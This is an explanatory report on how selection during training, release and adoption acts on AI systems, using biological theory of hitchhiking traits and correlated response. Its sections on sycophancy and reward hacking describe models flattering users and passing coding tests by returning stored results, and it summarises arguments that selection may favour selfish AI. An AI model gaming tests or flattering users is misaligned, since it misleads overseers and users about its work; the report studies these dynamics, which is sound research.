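# Hitchhiking traits and correlated response in the selection of AI systems

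## Background: how selection acts on AI systems

Selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common than others because of how they differ. Breeders practised it long before biologists developed a theory of it for plants and animals. The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because people often choose among variants of them. Training makes some of a model's answers more likely than others, a developer releases one candidate model and drops the rest, and customers choose one product over another. Each choice is based on some property, such as accuracy or price. Properties that nobody selected for can also change if they tend to occur together with the selected one.

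In this report, a trait is any measurable property of a model or its outputs, such as the average length of its answers or how often it agrees with a user who is wrong. A variant's fitness is how strongly training rewards, release decisions or user adoption favour it. A hitchhiking trait spreads or declines because it is correlated with a selected trait, not because it affects fitness itself. Wordiness, habits of refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) are candidates in today's chatbots. Whether they are hitchhikers depends on what causes them to spread or decline, since a trait can accompany success without contributing to it.

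### Variation, inheritance and fitness

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three necessary conditions. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more descendants than others. A dog breeder, for example, could not select among identical dogs. If puppies did not resemble their parents, the breeder's choice would not affect the next generation. If every dog had the same number of puppies, the breed's average traits would change only by chance.

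These conditions do not require genes. Hendrycks (2023) used them in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an early statement that selection pressures act on AI systems. He replaces inheritance with "retention", which requires only that each version resemble the one before it. Copying a model or imitating an earlier model's behaviour meets this requirement. Even developers who train a model from scratch usually reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

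Fitness depends on the environment, so a variant that does well in one environment can fail in another. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a mathematical example in *Alignment by Socialization*. Each copy of an agent must either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct, and only the copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. In a test environment that rewards only the task, a lineage (a series of models, each derived from an earlier one or from its training recipe) grows fastest if every copy pursues the task. In an environment that instead rewards conduct in one generation out of five, that lineage dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The lineage with the best long-run growth there has 80 per cent of its copies pursue the task and 20 per cent observe the rule, even though a single copy choosing with these probabilities succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80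 per cent for one that always chooses the task. The example relies on the strong assumptions that all copies face the same conditions at once and that a copy that takes the wrong action leaves no descendants.

### The answers of one model during training

The smallest population relevant here exists within a single model. A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and for any prompt it assigns a probability to every possible answer. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each pair of prompt and answer as a member of a population. The answers vary, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) carry the answers' probabilities from one step to the next, and the training signal selects among the answers.

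A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then show it example answers and adjust its weights to make such answers more probable. Selection happens before fine-tuning, when people write or choose the examples. The model learns the examples' content along with any other traits they share. If the good answers are also long and deferential, the model learns to give long, deferential answers.

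Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces itself. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the version that Soubki and colleagues studied, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch at every step, and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the others in its group. One of their experiments used 16 arithmetic questions per step and eight answers per question over 100 steps, for a total of 12,800 answers per run.

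Most requests lack the kind of easily checked answer that an arithmetic problem has, so developers commonly use a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, the reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and its scores then serve as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of training on human preferences. Some other methods adjust the main model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both approaches select for answers that the people comparing them judge to be better. Hendrycks pointed out that this could reward a model for agreeing with people who are mistaken, because people who mean to reward it for being right are in practice rewarding it for saying what they think is right.

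In this population, an answer's fitness is the ratio of its probability after a training step to its probability before, so an answer that goes from 2 per cent to 3 per cent has a fitness of 1.5. Any trait of the text itself is inherited exactly because, as Soubki and colleagues note, a sycophantic response stays sycophantic whichever version of the model produced it. Traits measured inside the model, such as a pattern of activity, are less stable, because an update can change how the model represents the same thing.

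### Candidate models and adopted models

Before releasing a model, developers usually save copies at different points of a training run, try different data mixtures or reward settings, and compare the results. These candidates form a second population. Developers select among them using test scores, running costs, safety checks and staff judgement, and the chosen model's weights, training recipe or data become the starting point for the next version. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) attributes control of this process, at least initially, to the people who decide which systems receive computing resources and hence which lineages grow.

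Choosing a model for release resembles selective breeding. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, describes the classical case as truncation selection, in which animals above a threshold breed and the others do not. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, where fitness varies by degrees.

The third population consists of the models that users and firms adopt. These products vary, and buyers select among them without any one person setting the criteria. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, observe that ordinary markets loosely meet Lewontin's conditions, since new products mostly descend from earlier ones and consumer preferences determine which product lines continue. Developers keep what sold, and competitors imitate it. Language models can also pass on traits through the text they produce, which most products can't do.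 Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, notes that text written by models enters the data that developers use to train later models. A habit of one widely used chatbot can therefore appear in another company's product without anyone copying it on purpose.

The three populations feed into one another, but selection may favor different traits in each. A reward model may score flattery highly, a developer may reject a candidate model because of it, and users might have chosen that candidate if they had been given the chance. Some of the populations are also easier to study than others. A researcher with access to a model's weights can calculate how much more or less probable training made each sampled answer. But companies mostly keep their records of rejected candidates private, and a model's market share depends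 on its price, its advertising and the software it comes bundled with, as well as on its traits.

### Variance, covariance, correlation and regression

Four statistical terms recur wherever people study selection on several traits at once. The numbers below are invented for the purpose of explaining them.

| Model | Average answer length (words) | False agreement (% of test questions) |
|---|---|---|
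| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 150 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 15 |
| D | 250 | 30 |
| E | 300 | 25 |
| **Average** | **200** | **20** |

Variance measures how far the models spread around their average. It is calculated by squaring each model's distance from the average and then averaging the squares, which gives 5,000 for length and 50 for false agreement. Statisticians who work from a sample divide by one less than the number of cases, which makes the figures slightly larger. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the original units, about 71 words for length and about 7 percentage points for false agreement.

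Covariance measures whether two traits vary together. Model A is 100 words below average in length and 10 points below average in false agreement, and the product of these two differences is 1,000. The average of this product across all five models is the covariance, 400. A positive covariance means that models above average on one trait tend to be above average on the other.

The covariance of 400 is hard to interpret on its own. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and here equals 0.8. Regression fits a straight line that predicts one trait from another. The slope of the line is the covariance divided by the variance of the predicting trait. Here it is 400 divided by 5,000, or 0.08 points per word, so among these models every extra 100 words goes with 8 more points of false agreement. Rogers uses the same formula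 with fitness in place of the second trait.

Suppose a developer likes thorough answers and keeps only D and E. Average length rises from 200 words to 275, and average false agreement rises from 20 to 27.5 per cent, though the developer never looked at it. The table does not show that either trait causes the other. With only five models, a correlation this strong, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten even if the two traits were unrelated and each followed a bell curve.

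### Hendrycks's argument and the replies to it

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues from two premises that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between militaries wears down safety measures. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended.

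Hendrycks supports this argument with biological examples, two stories that he labels hypothetical, and a comparison to the history of web browsers. He does not score a set of models on their traits or estimate how far any trait affected their adoption. The closest he comes to data is a short history of safety properties, which are traits that bear on harm. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that came after it performed better on a wider range of tasks but were much harder to understand. On his account, developers gave up transparency because they wanted performance, which would make the loss of transparency a good candidate for a hitchhiking trait. But this is a single transition between two technologies, and one case is not enough to separate the effects of traits that changed together.

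Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have produced both meek, obedient dogs and fighting dogs, depending on what they wanted. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness would follow only if selection were blind, whereas people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. They accept Hendrycks's warning only for systems that copy themselves and compete without human supervision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that people select AI for being useful to them, so we should expect it to be submissive or sycophantic.

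Hendrycks also names sycophancy among the traits that could spread. Both sides therefore predict it, but from opposed premises, so finding sycophantic models would not show which side is right about selfishness.

A later exchange concerned who controls selection. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. After Boudry criticised the paper, Müller and colleagues wrote in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat, but that Boudry thinks they overstate how close it is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) found the distinction useful but hard to apply in governance until it is turned into measurable thresholds. Training and release fit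 the breeder scenario, while the market falls somewhere between the two.

### Limits of the comparison with biology

The comparison with biological selection requires heritable variation, and how far AI systems have it depends on what counts as an individual. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate variants of themselves. This objection is fair if the individual is one finished set of weights. It applies less to a model's answers during training, which vary from one sample to the next, or to candidates, which developers deliberately vary.

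That deliberateness is a large difference from biology. Engineers have some understanding of what a change will do, so AI systems can change in large steps, while organisms mostly change in small ones. Developers can also edit a trait directly, by adding training examples aimed at it, without waiting for a suitable variant to appear. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presenting the work of Müller and his co-authors, added that AI can inherit acquired traits, which organisms generally cannot. What a model learns in training stays in its weights, and its successors may start from those weights.

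However, people who select with foresight do not foresee every trait they will change. Darwin, quoted by Soubki and colleagues, warned that a breeder who selects one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". A more powerful search does not correct a wrong aim either. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares evolution by selection alone with versions in which individuals pass on what they learn, or generate and test variants of themselves. In its model, when the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the population's measured performance keeps improving.

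In principle, developers can inspect variants far more closely than a dog breeder can, because they have access to every weight. In practice, they may have to judge by outward behaviour. Müller and his co-authors raised this point against Boudry, who concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that it is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that breeders worked that way for millennia. Behavioural tests reveal only the traits they were written to detect.

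Inheritance is also messier in AI systems than in animals. It can run through weights, data or training recipes. A copy of the weights passes on almost everything, while a recipe may pass on only general tendencies. Boudry and Friederich observe that as developers share innovations across lineages, the lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction" as an explanation. Two models may resemble each other because they share an ancestor, because one learned from the other's text, or because both companies bought similar data. The answers of a single model are even more entangled because they all depend on the same weights, so a training step that rewards one answer also changes the probability of answers that nobody sampled or scored.

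## Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

A developer who keeps only the wordiest of several models may also end up with more false agreement, without having looked at it. In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober gave biologists terms for the difference between a trait that causes success and a trait that merely accompanies it. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) restates them. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

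### Sober's sorting toy

Sober illustrated the distinction with a child's toy containing balls of three sizes. The large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. Disks with holes divide the inside of the toy, and the holes get narrower from top to bottom. When a child gathers the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the red ones stay at the top. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there is selection of small balls and selection of green balls, since they are the same balls. But there is selection for small size only, because whether a ball fits through a hole depends on its size.

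This suggests a test in which we change one trait, leave the others alone, and see whether fitness changes. Painting the large balls green and the small balls red would not change which ones fall. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, applies the test to hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. An animal whose heart pumped silently would presumably do well, but one whose heart thumped without pumping would die. Geneticists can run a similar test on two genes that always occur together in nature by disabling each gene in turn and then both.

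In *From Toys to Games*, Luque (2016) objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter. He imagines ten birds that reach an island with plenty of food, where one pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Every bird survives and has young, but the fast pair's descendants become a growing share of the population. Luque replaces the toy with a computer game in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. Reinforcement learning resembles this game more than the toy, because fitness there also varies by degrees. Luque's objection does not affect the causal definition, which he uses himself.

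### By-products in genetics and anatomy

Geneticists have long recognised two ways a trait can spread without selection for it. A single gene may have two effects, so selection for the useful effect also spreads the other. Or two genes may lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit both, and selection for one also spreads the other, even if it is useless or harmful. Biologists call the second process genetic hitchhiking, and John Maynard Smith and John Haigh published the classic mathematical analysis of it in 1974. The wider sense of "hitchhiking trait" covers both processes.

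In 1979, Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould drew attention to another kind of by-product, which they called a "spandrel". In architecture, the word can mean the tapering triangular surface between two arches supporting a dome. Anyone who builds a dome on arches gets these surfaces, whether or not they are useful. Some features of organisms may likewise result from how the other parts fit together. A chatbot's answer is longer with ten caveats than without them, so a developer who rewards caveats will tend to get longer answers too.

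### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection cannot support Sober's distinction when two traits always occur together. He developed the argument with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Sober reconstructs it in four premises, which are easiest to follow with the example of the heart:

1. If there is selection for pumping blood but not for thumping, some statements about what would happen in other circumstances must be true. For example, if some hearts pumped without thumping and others thumped without pumping, pumping would spread and thumping would not.
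2. Such statements can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps an organism depends too much on its circumstances.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude that there is never selection for one of two inseparable traits without selection for the other.

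Sober accepts that selection has no mind and that claims about selection for a trait imply claims about other circumstances, but he denies that dependence on circumstances rules out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and every other body, yet there are laws of gravity. His biological example is the geneticist Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, an excess of males produces selection for having daughters. Some philosophers would not call this a law, because it follows from mathematics and not from observation. Sober replies that a mathematical model is enough to support statements about other circumstances, which is all the argument requires.

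Sober's other reply is that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini already concede the main point, because they agree that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find the cause by trying neat whisky and then iced water. According to Sober, biologists do the same thing when they manipulate one trait at a time. If pumping blood causes animals to leave more offspring and thumping does not, then there is selection for pumping and not for thumping. These are the same fact, so no further mechanism has to connect them. This reply is convincing for any two traits that affect fitness differently, even if they never occur apart. Sober adds that Fodor later denied that the book rejects such claims, and said its thesis was only that there can be no general theory of selection for traits, which the test does not need.

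Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also pointed out that what a sieve selects depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles and a gold prospector wants the largest. Sober agrees, but colour is irrelevant to both the cook and the prospector. Selection among AI systems often involves people with intentions, but their intentions don't settle what is being selected for. If raters mean to reward accuracy but in fact reward agreement, as Hendrycks warned, there is selection for agreement.

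### One trait under several descriptions

Fodor also asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their environment. The writer Steven Poole answered that for polar bears in the wild these are the same trait, and credited the philosopher Tim Lewens with making the point in a letter. Being white is how a bear matches the snow. A biologist could also say that the bear's hair lacks pigment, or that the bear is hard for seals to see. These descriptions refer to different steps or levels of one causal process, so they are not alternatives in the way that size and colour are in the toy.

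In running the test, researchers should hold constant the traits that might be rival causes, but not the effects through which the tested trait works. Suppose they changed a white bear's colour but kept it equally hard to see. Its hunting would not suffer, and they might wrongly conclude that whiteness is a hitchhiking trait. Similarly, writing out intermediate steps may help a model reach the right answer to an arithmetic problem. A reward for correct answers would then select for writing out the steps, but not for filler of the same length, even if the scoring program reads only the final number.

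Sober's account also raises the question of whether selection consists of differences in overall fitness or of the effects of particular traits. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* defends the second view with an example from Sober's 1984 book. Animals of type A are more vulnerable to disease and animals of type B to predators, but equal numbers of each survive. Their overall fitness is the same, so neither type becomes more common, even though disease selects against A and predators select against B. If selection is defined by overall fitness, there is no selection in this population, which seems wrong.

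In 2004, Ulrika Candolin published a laboratory study of the water boatman, an aquatic insect whose males have broad, claw-like segments called palae at the ends of their front legs. When males competed with one another, a large body helped them mate and large palae hindered them. Because larger males also tended to have larger palae, the two effects cancelled out, and males with large and small palae mated about equally often. When females chose mates, they favoured large palae, and body size was merely correlated with success. Body size was therefore selected for in the first setting and a hitchhiking trait in the second. A trait of AI systems could change roles in the same way between training, release and adoption. Selection may also still be acting on a trait whose average does not change.

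### The widowbird's tail

We can apply the test to a real case, the long-tailed widowbird. Males have tails about half a metre long, which they display in flight over their territories. Darwin proposed that such ornaments evolved because females prefer them. A correlation between tail length and mating success would be weak evidence for this, since healthy males might have both longer tails and better territories. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, therefore changed the males' tail length experimentally.

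Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* describes how Andersson caught nine matched groups of four males in Kenya and randomly assigned the treatments within each group. He cut one male's tail to about 15 centimetres and glued the removed feathers onto another male's tail, lengthening it by about 25 centimetres. He cut and reglued the third male's tail to check whether the operation itself had an effect, and only banded the fourth. He then counted the nests with eggs or young in each territory. The treatment groups had not differed significantly before the experiment, but afterwards the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests. The operation did not significantly change how often the birds made display flights or confronted other males. Males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others did, which counts against the idea that long tails work by deterring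 rivals.

By Sober's test, this is good evidence of selection for tail length. But Soubki and colleagues open their paper on language models with the widowbird's tail as an example of a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. They report the experimental result correctly, but add that an artificially lengthened tail does not give a bird more surviving descendants. The experiment did not measure surviving descendants. Andersson counted nests, and he told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that DNA methods for establishing paternity were not yet available. Males with longer tails did attract more mates, and there is no evidence that they lost this advantage in other ways, so the tail is a poor example of a hitchhiking trait.

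Why females prefer long tails is a separate question. The Stanford authors suggest that a long tail may be a sign of good genes, or that the preference may be left over from a time when tail length helped females recognise their own species. Andersson said that his brief experiment could not settle this, and in 2016 he knew of no further study of mate choice in the species. On either explanation, females today respond to the tail itself. Choosers need not respond to every conspicuous feature, however. In the related red-collared widowbird, Pryke, Andersson and Lawes (2001), in *Sexual Selection of Multiple Handicaps in the Red-Collared Widowbird*, found that females chose males by tail length but not by the colour that carotenoid pigments produce. (The Andersson of that study is Staffan, an unrelated former student.)

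A sign of quality becomes a cause of success once people rely on it to choose. If people comparing chatbot answers start to treat length as a sign of care, there is selection for length, even if longer answers are no more careful.

### Three cases from AI

The test is easier to apply to AI if we separate three things that can coincide but often don't. The intended target is what the developer wants. The rewarded property is what the scoring procedure records, such as a user's approval or the number of tests passed. The cause of the reward is whatever feature of an answer would change the score if only that feature changed.

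| Case | Intended target | Rewarded property | Cause of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user likes agreement as such | Accurate answers | The user's approval | Agreement | Selection for agreement |
| A user checks answers, and the correct ones happen to be long | Accurate answers | Correctness | Correctness | Length hitchhikes |
| A program grades code by running tests | Working software | Tests passed | Anything that makes the tests pass | Selection for skill and for shortcuts |

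Researchers can vary whether an answer agrees with a person's belief without changing the answer. Suppose a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read material that leads them to believe the capital is either Canberra or Sydney, then show everyone the model's answer. Because its accuracy, length and tone stay the same, higher approval among those who already agreed would show that agreement causes approval. The experiment is easier with a reward model, because researchers can change the belief that the user states in the prompt and score the same answer again.

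Where approval depends on agreement in this way, sycophancy spreads because of its own effect on fitness, so it is not a hitchhiking trait. This is true even if the developer never wanted it and users don't realise they are rewarding it. Sycophancy could be a hitchhiking trait if a grader rewarded only correctness and users were usually right, because correct answers would then usually agree with the user. Soubki and colleagues created a similar situation by putting users' hints into arithmetic questions and rewarding only correct answers.

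A researcher could test the effect of length by shortening the correct answers without removing any content and padding the wrong ones. If the scores stay the same, length has no effect of its own and is hitchhiking on correctness. It is hard to change one trait of a text without changing others, since a shorter answer may also sound more confident. Where such edits are impossible, researchers have to estimate each trait's effect from how traits and fitness vary together.

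The distinction also affects which remedy works. If length is only hitchhiking on correctness, a developer can add short correct answers to the training examples until the two are no longer correlated. This fails for sycophancy when users reward agreement, because they would mark down any accurate answer that contradicted them. The developer would have to change who judges the answers or how they judge them.

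### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule to obtain reward without doing what the developer intended. In the coding case, a program might recognise the test inputs and return stored results instead of calculating them. Deleting the stored results would lower the score, so they cause the reward, and there is selection for the shortcut. Hitchhiking can occur without such a flaw, since a rule that rewarded only correct answers could still make answers longer.

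Soubki and colleagues also separate the two phenomena, but they define a hitchhiker more loosely than Sober does, as a trait that the reward function does not "explicitly" target. A reward model may give flattering answers higher scores even though nobody designed it to. Flattery could then count as a hitchhiker by their definition, although by Sober's causal test there is selection for it. The trait in their simplified simulation meets Sober's stricter test for a hitchhiker, because they gave it no influence on the reward.

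Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. It concerns the relation between the rewarded property and the intended target. For example, passing a set of tests may be a good sign that a program works if nobody wrote the program with those tests in mind. After strong selection for passing, more of the high-scoring programs may have used shortcuts, so the same score is weaker evidence that a program works. Hitchhiking concerns a further trait, which can change while the measure remains accurate. A developer who checked only whether scores still reflected how well programs worked would miss that change.

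Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an aim the developer did not intend, even though the training rewards were correct. Suppose a developer trains a robot to leave buildings where the exits, and only the exits, have green doors. The robot might learn to look for exits or to look for green doors. During training, both aims produce the same routes and earn the same rewards. This is closer to Fodor's puzzle than the toy is, because swapping one aim for the other would not change the robot's success in any training building. Training selects for reaching the exit, but not for one aim over the other. Which aim the robot acquires depends on something else, such as how easily it detects colours, and the developer may not find out which it has until it enters a building where the green door leads to a cupboard.

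## Correlated response: how selecting one trait moves another

A correlated response is a change in one trait caused by selection on another. For example, a dairy farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk may also change the herd's fertility. To predict the size of such a change before breeding begins, biologists start with an equation that is true of any changing population. The equation can't be used for prediction by itself, so they add assumptions about inheritance.

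### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory, published his equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from little more than the definition of an average. Suppose variant i makes up a share qᵢ of the population before selection and qᵢ′ afterwards. Its relative fitness wᵢ is qᵢ′ divided by qᵢ, so the average fitness is always 1. The variant has trait value zᵢ and its descendants have zᵢ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is any difference between parent and offspring. Writing Σ for a sum over all variants and E for an average, we get:

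Change in the average trait
= Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + dᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ
= (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + Σqᵢwᵢdᵢ
= Cov(w, z) + E(wd)

The part in brackets equals the covariance of fitness and the trait because average fitness is 1. This is the selection term, which biologists also call the selection differential, or S. The transmission term, E(wd), is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness.

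The developer who kept only models D and E out of five raised each one's share of the population from a fifth to a half, so each has a fitness of 2.5. The other three have a fitness of 0. Fitness times false agreement averages 27.5 across the five models, and subtracting the old average false agreement of 20 gives a selection term of 7.5 percentage points. If the developer then trains a successor from each of the two, and each successor agrees falsely 3 points less often than its parent, the transmission term is −3 and the total change is 4.5 points.

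The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the change. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is worth knowing if you are learning the game, and that the equation is valuable because it gives a general definition of selection. Soubki and colleagues use it to account for changes in language models that have already happened, and say that forecasting would require further assumptions.

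### The breeder's equation

The breeder's equation adds an assumption about how closely offspring resemble their parents. It predicts that the change in a trait's average, R, will be

R = h²S

where h² is the trait's heritability, the share of its variance that parents pass on. If D and E are 75 words wordier than average and the heritability of length is 0.4, their successors should be 30 words wordier than the original five. The other 45 words disappear because part of what made D and E stand out was not heritable, such as luck in the answers they happened to give during the test. In the Price equation, this loss is a transmission term of −45.

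Rogers shows that the same prediction can also be written as the heritable variance multiplied by the selection gradient, β. For a single trait, β is the slope of fitness on the trait, which equals S divided by the trait's total variance. Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, prefer this version because it separates the strength of selection from the population's ability to respond. They imagine two populations with the same β of 0.1 and the same non-heritable variance of 10, but heritable variances of 10 and 5. The responses are 1 and 0.5, but the heritabilities are 0.5 and 0.33, which understates the difference between the populations. Two populations with the same heritable variance would respond equally to the same gradient, but their heritabilities would differ if one had more random noise.

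### Lande's equation, with a worked example

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande extended this to several traits:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the list of changes in the trait averages, and β is the list of selection gradients. Each gradient is the effect of one trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held constant, and biologists usually estimate it by regression. G is the heritable covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies in ways that offspring inherit and how much the inherited differences in each pair of traits vary together.

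Suppose a developer scores a population of models on capability and on candour, meaning how readily they admit doubts and mistakes. The figures are invented:

| G | Capability | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 1 | −0.3 |
| **Candour** | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The gradient is 0.4 on capability and 0 on candour. A model that scores one point higher on capability than an equally candid rival therefore has a relative fitness 0.4 higher, while candour makes no difference to fitness. Each trait's change is the sum of a direct part, from selection on the trait itself, and an indirect part, from selection on the other trait:

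Change in capability = (1 × 0.4) + (−0.3 × 0) = 0.4
Change in candour = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.3 × 0.4) = −0.12

Candour falls although nothing selects against it, because the more capable models tend to be the less candid ones and pass on both traits. It is a hitchhiking trait in this population. With other covariances, the same selection has different side effects:

| Heritable covariance | Change in capability | Change in candour |
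|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.12 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.12 |

Candour can fall even when selection favours it. With a covariance of −0.3 and a gradient of 0.1 on candour, the direct part is +0.05 and the indirect part is still −0.12, so candour falls by 0.07. Capability rises by only 0.37. A large enough gradient on candour would stop it from falling.

Growth and survival in farmed giant freshwater prawns are an example of traits with near-zero genetic covariance. *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase* reports a genetic correlation between weight and survival of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.09, and no significant change in survival as the prawns grew faster.

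*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports a large correlated response in computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The ancestor could perform each of two logical operations, OR and EQU, once. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, the evolved programs also came to perform OR an average of 21.1 times. When they rewarded EQU and punished OR, every program lost OR, so direct selection against OR was enough to reverse the correlated response.

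Researchers can also use the equation in reverse, to estimate the selection that might have produced observed differences. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, explains how Stevan Arnold did this for garter snakes in California. Inland snakes have about 16 more vertebrae in the body and 10 more in the tail than coastal ones. Arnold estimated G from about 1,000 offspring of 100 mothers and found a positive covariance between the two counts. He estimated that 49 per cent of the difference in tail vertebrae was a by-product of selection on the body, while only 9 per cent of the difference in body vertebrae was a by-product of selection on the tail. The calculation assumes that G stayed constant while the populations diverged and that selection, not chance, caused the divergence.

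### What sets the size of a correlated response

The fall in candour is the product of four numbers:

0.4 × 1 × 0.71 × (−0.42) = −0.12

The response of candour to selection for capability is the product of four quantities: the selection gradient on capability, the heritable standard deviations of capability and candour, and the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits. Doubling any of them doubles the response, and if any is zero, candour does not respond. If a developer's models were all equally candid, even strong selection for capability could not reduce their candour this way. Soubki and colleagues likewise point out that a trait cannot spread if none of a model's answers show it.

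Breeders often measure the strength of selection as an intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the population average. Keeping the best 40 per cent gives an intensity of about 1. If scores follow a bell curve, picking the single best of 100 candidates gives about 2.5, so the expected side effects in that generation are about two and a half times as large.

Selecting on one trait changes another only if inherited differences in the two traits are correlated. Traits can also be correlated in the measured population because of something that offspring do not inherit. If a developer tested some models with a system prompt that made them more careful and less candid, the two scores would be correlated, but selecting on one would not change the other in the next version.

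### Why forecasts fail over many generations

Lande's equation predicts the change in traits over one generation. Repeating the calculation ten times with the same numbers gives a total fall in candour of 1.2, which is correct only if G and β stay constant. If the covariance instead halved after each generation, the total fall would be about 0.24.

Selection changes G by using up the variation it acts on. Once every model has the feature that made some of them more capable, that feature no longer distinguishes them. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* reports this effect in *Brassica rapa*, a relative of the turnip. The G of unselected control plants correctly predicted the direction of most responses, but selection for tall plants sharply reduced the genetic variance in height. Predictions based on the tall plants' G would have badly underestimated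 how far height and scent had moved.

Relations between traits also become nonlinear at the extremes. Lande's equation treats inheritance as linear, so a parent twice as far from the average has offspring twice as far from it. *Eggspot Number and Sexual Selection in the Cichlid Fish Astatotilapia burtoni* describes an experiment in which researchers bred fish for more or fewer of the egg-like spots on their fins. The heritability they calculated from the responses was nearly twice as high in the lower half of the range as in the upper half. The relation between a trait and fitness may be nonlinear too. Extra capability might win many users at first and hardly any once a model can do everything they ask, in which case β shrinks. A trait such as the percentage of mistakes a model admits also can't fall below zero.

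The covariance between traits can even change sign. That possibility came out of a puzzle in animal breeding.

### Unequal responses

G is symmetric, so a gradient of 0.4 on candour alone should lower capability by 0.12, just as the same gradient on capability lowers candour by 0.12. Breeders, however, repeatedly found that such pairs of responses did not match.

Falconer (1960), in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, treated growth on a rich diet and on a poor diet as two traits. He selected some lines of mice for growth on one diet and some for growth on the other, and in every generation he raised a few mice from each line on the other diet. This gave him two estimates of the genetic correlation between the traits. Over the first four generations the estimates agreed, at 0.67 and 0.65, but over generations 5 to 13 they were 1.25 and −0.02. A true correlation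 cannot exceed 1, so the formula used to estimate it no longer fitted the results.

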